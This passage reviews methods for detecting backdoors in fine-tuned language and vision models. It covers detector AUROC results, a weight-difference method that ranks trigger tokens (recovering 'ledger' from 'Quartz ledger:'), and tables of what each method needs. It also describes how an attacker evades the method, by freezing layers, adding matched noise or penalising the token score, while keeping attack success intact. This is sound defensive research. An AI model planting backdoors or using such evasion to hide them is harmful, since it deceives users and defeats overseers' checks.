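| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

The classifier did better than the simpler methods on most models, but not on Qwen3-32B. The last column understates its method's performance because the direction comes from a singular value decomposition, which leaves its sign arbitrary. Reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.251 into 0.749, but a defender would need a known backdoor to choose the sign.

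All these detectors flag triggered prompts in a model that has a backdoor. They don't test whether a model has one, and they have nothing to flag until someone uses the trigger.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger itself, without running the suspect model. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model at one matrix, and let $x_k$ be the vector that token *k* normally brings to that matrix. Khilar obtains $x_k$ by running the original model on a few neutral sentence openings followed by the token. The token's raw score is

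$$s_k = \|\Delta W x_k\|$$

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that layer. It measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to this token.

Raw scores mostly reflect the starting model, so Khilar standardises each token's score against its scores in clean fine-tunes. A token that scores 20 in the suspect model and 19 ± 2 in clean models is half a standard deviation above normal. A token that scores 7 in the suspect model and 5 ± 0.5 in clean models is four standard deviations above normal, so it ranks higher. For one model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

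CKA or Spearman correlation on the same weights would probably not have revealed the backdoor, because fine-tuning changed the matrices by only about 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. If a change of that size were random noise, both scores would exceed 0.99999, with or without a backdoor. Khilar's method succeeds because it tests the difference for a much narrower property, and because the benign control applies to each token separately.

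The method finds a trace of the trigger, but a layer can contain a clear trace without being necessary to the attack. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar froze the first 13 layers during the attack, then added noise to them, matching the size of the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning. The method recovered none of the triggers, and the ASR stayed at 1.00. In a layer comparison, those layers would look slightly changed even though they were not used to plant the backdoor. Adding the token's score to the training objective as a penalty also defeated the method without lowering the ASR or clean accuracy. All the models were small, with at most about half a billion parameters.

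### What the examiner must have

The table lists what each method needs besides the suspect model.

| Method | Clean model | Trigger | Inputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA or Spearman on weights | The original | No | None | Benign copies as a control |
| CKA on activations | The original | Only for changes confined to triggered inputs | A probe set | Benign copies as a control |
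| FedCC | The global model | No | None | A majority of honest clients |
| Trigger-activated change or backdoor direction | None | Yes | Clean inputs | None |
| Sparse feature shifts | The original | Yes | Prompts | A sparse autoencoder |
| Removal with a dummy backdoor | None | No | Prompts with suitable answers | The attack's purpose |
| Khilar's token ranking | The original | No | Short texts, for the original only | About six clean fine-tunes |

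The most direct measurements need the trigger, which a defender rarely has. A few methods need only the suspect model's weights, but they are much less reliable. Karayalçin and colleagues check whether the weights in a vision transformer's early layers align unusually well with the output for one class. This takes about a minute and detects two attacks with subtle triggers, but it fails on patch triggers.

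Only one of the feature and parameter measures that Tajalli and colleagues used can be computed from weights alone. It is an upper bound on how strongly any channel can amplify its input. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 6.09 for a clean network, 6.59 for one with a BadNets backdoor and 3.60 for one with Grond, so neither a high nor a low value reliably indicates an attack. DFBA stood out, at 17.8. When the researchers retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, their ranking on this measure was largely different each time.

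If an examiner has the original model, Khilar's ranking may suggest a token, and testing phrases that contain it may reveal a working trigger. The examiner can then run both models with and without that trigger to measure the backdoor's own effect, which a layer score between the two models can't isolate.
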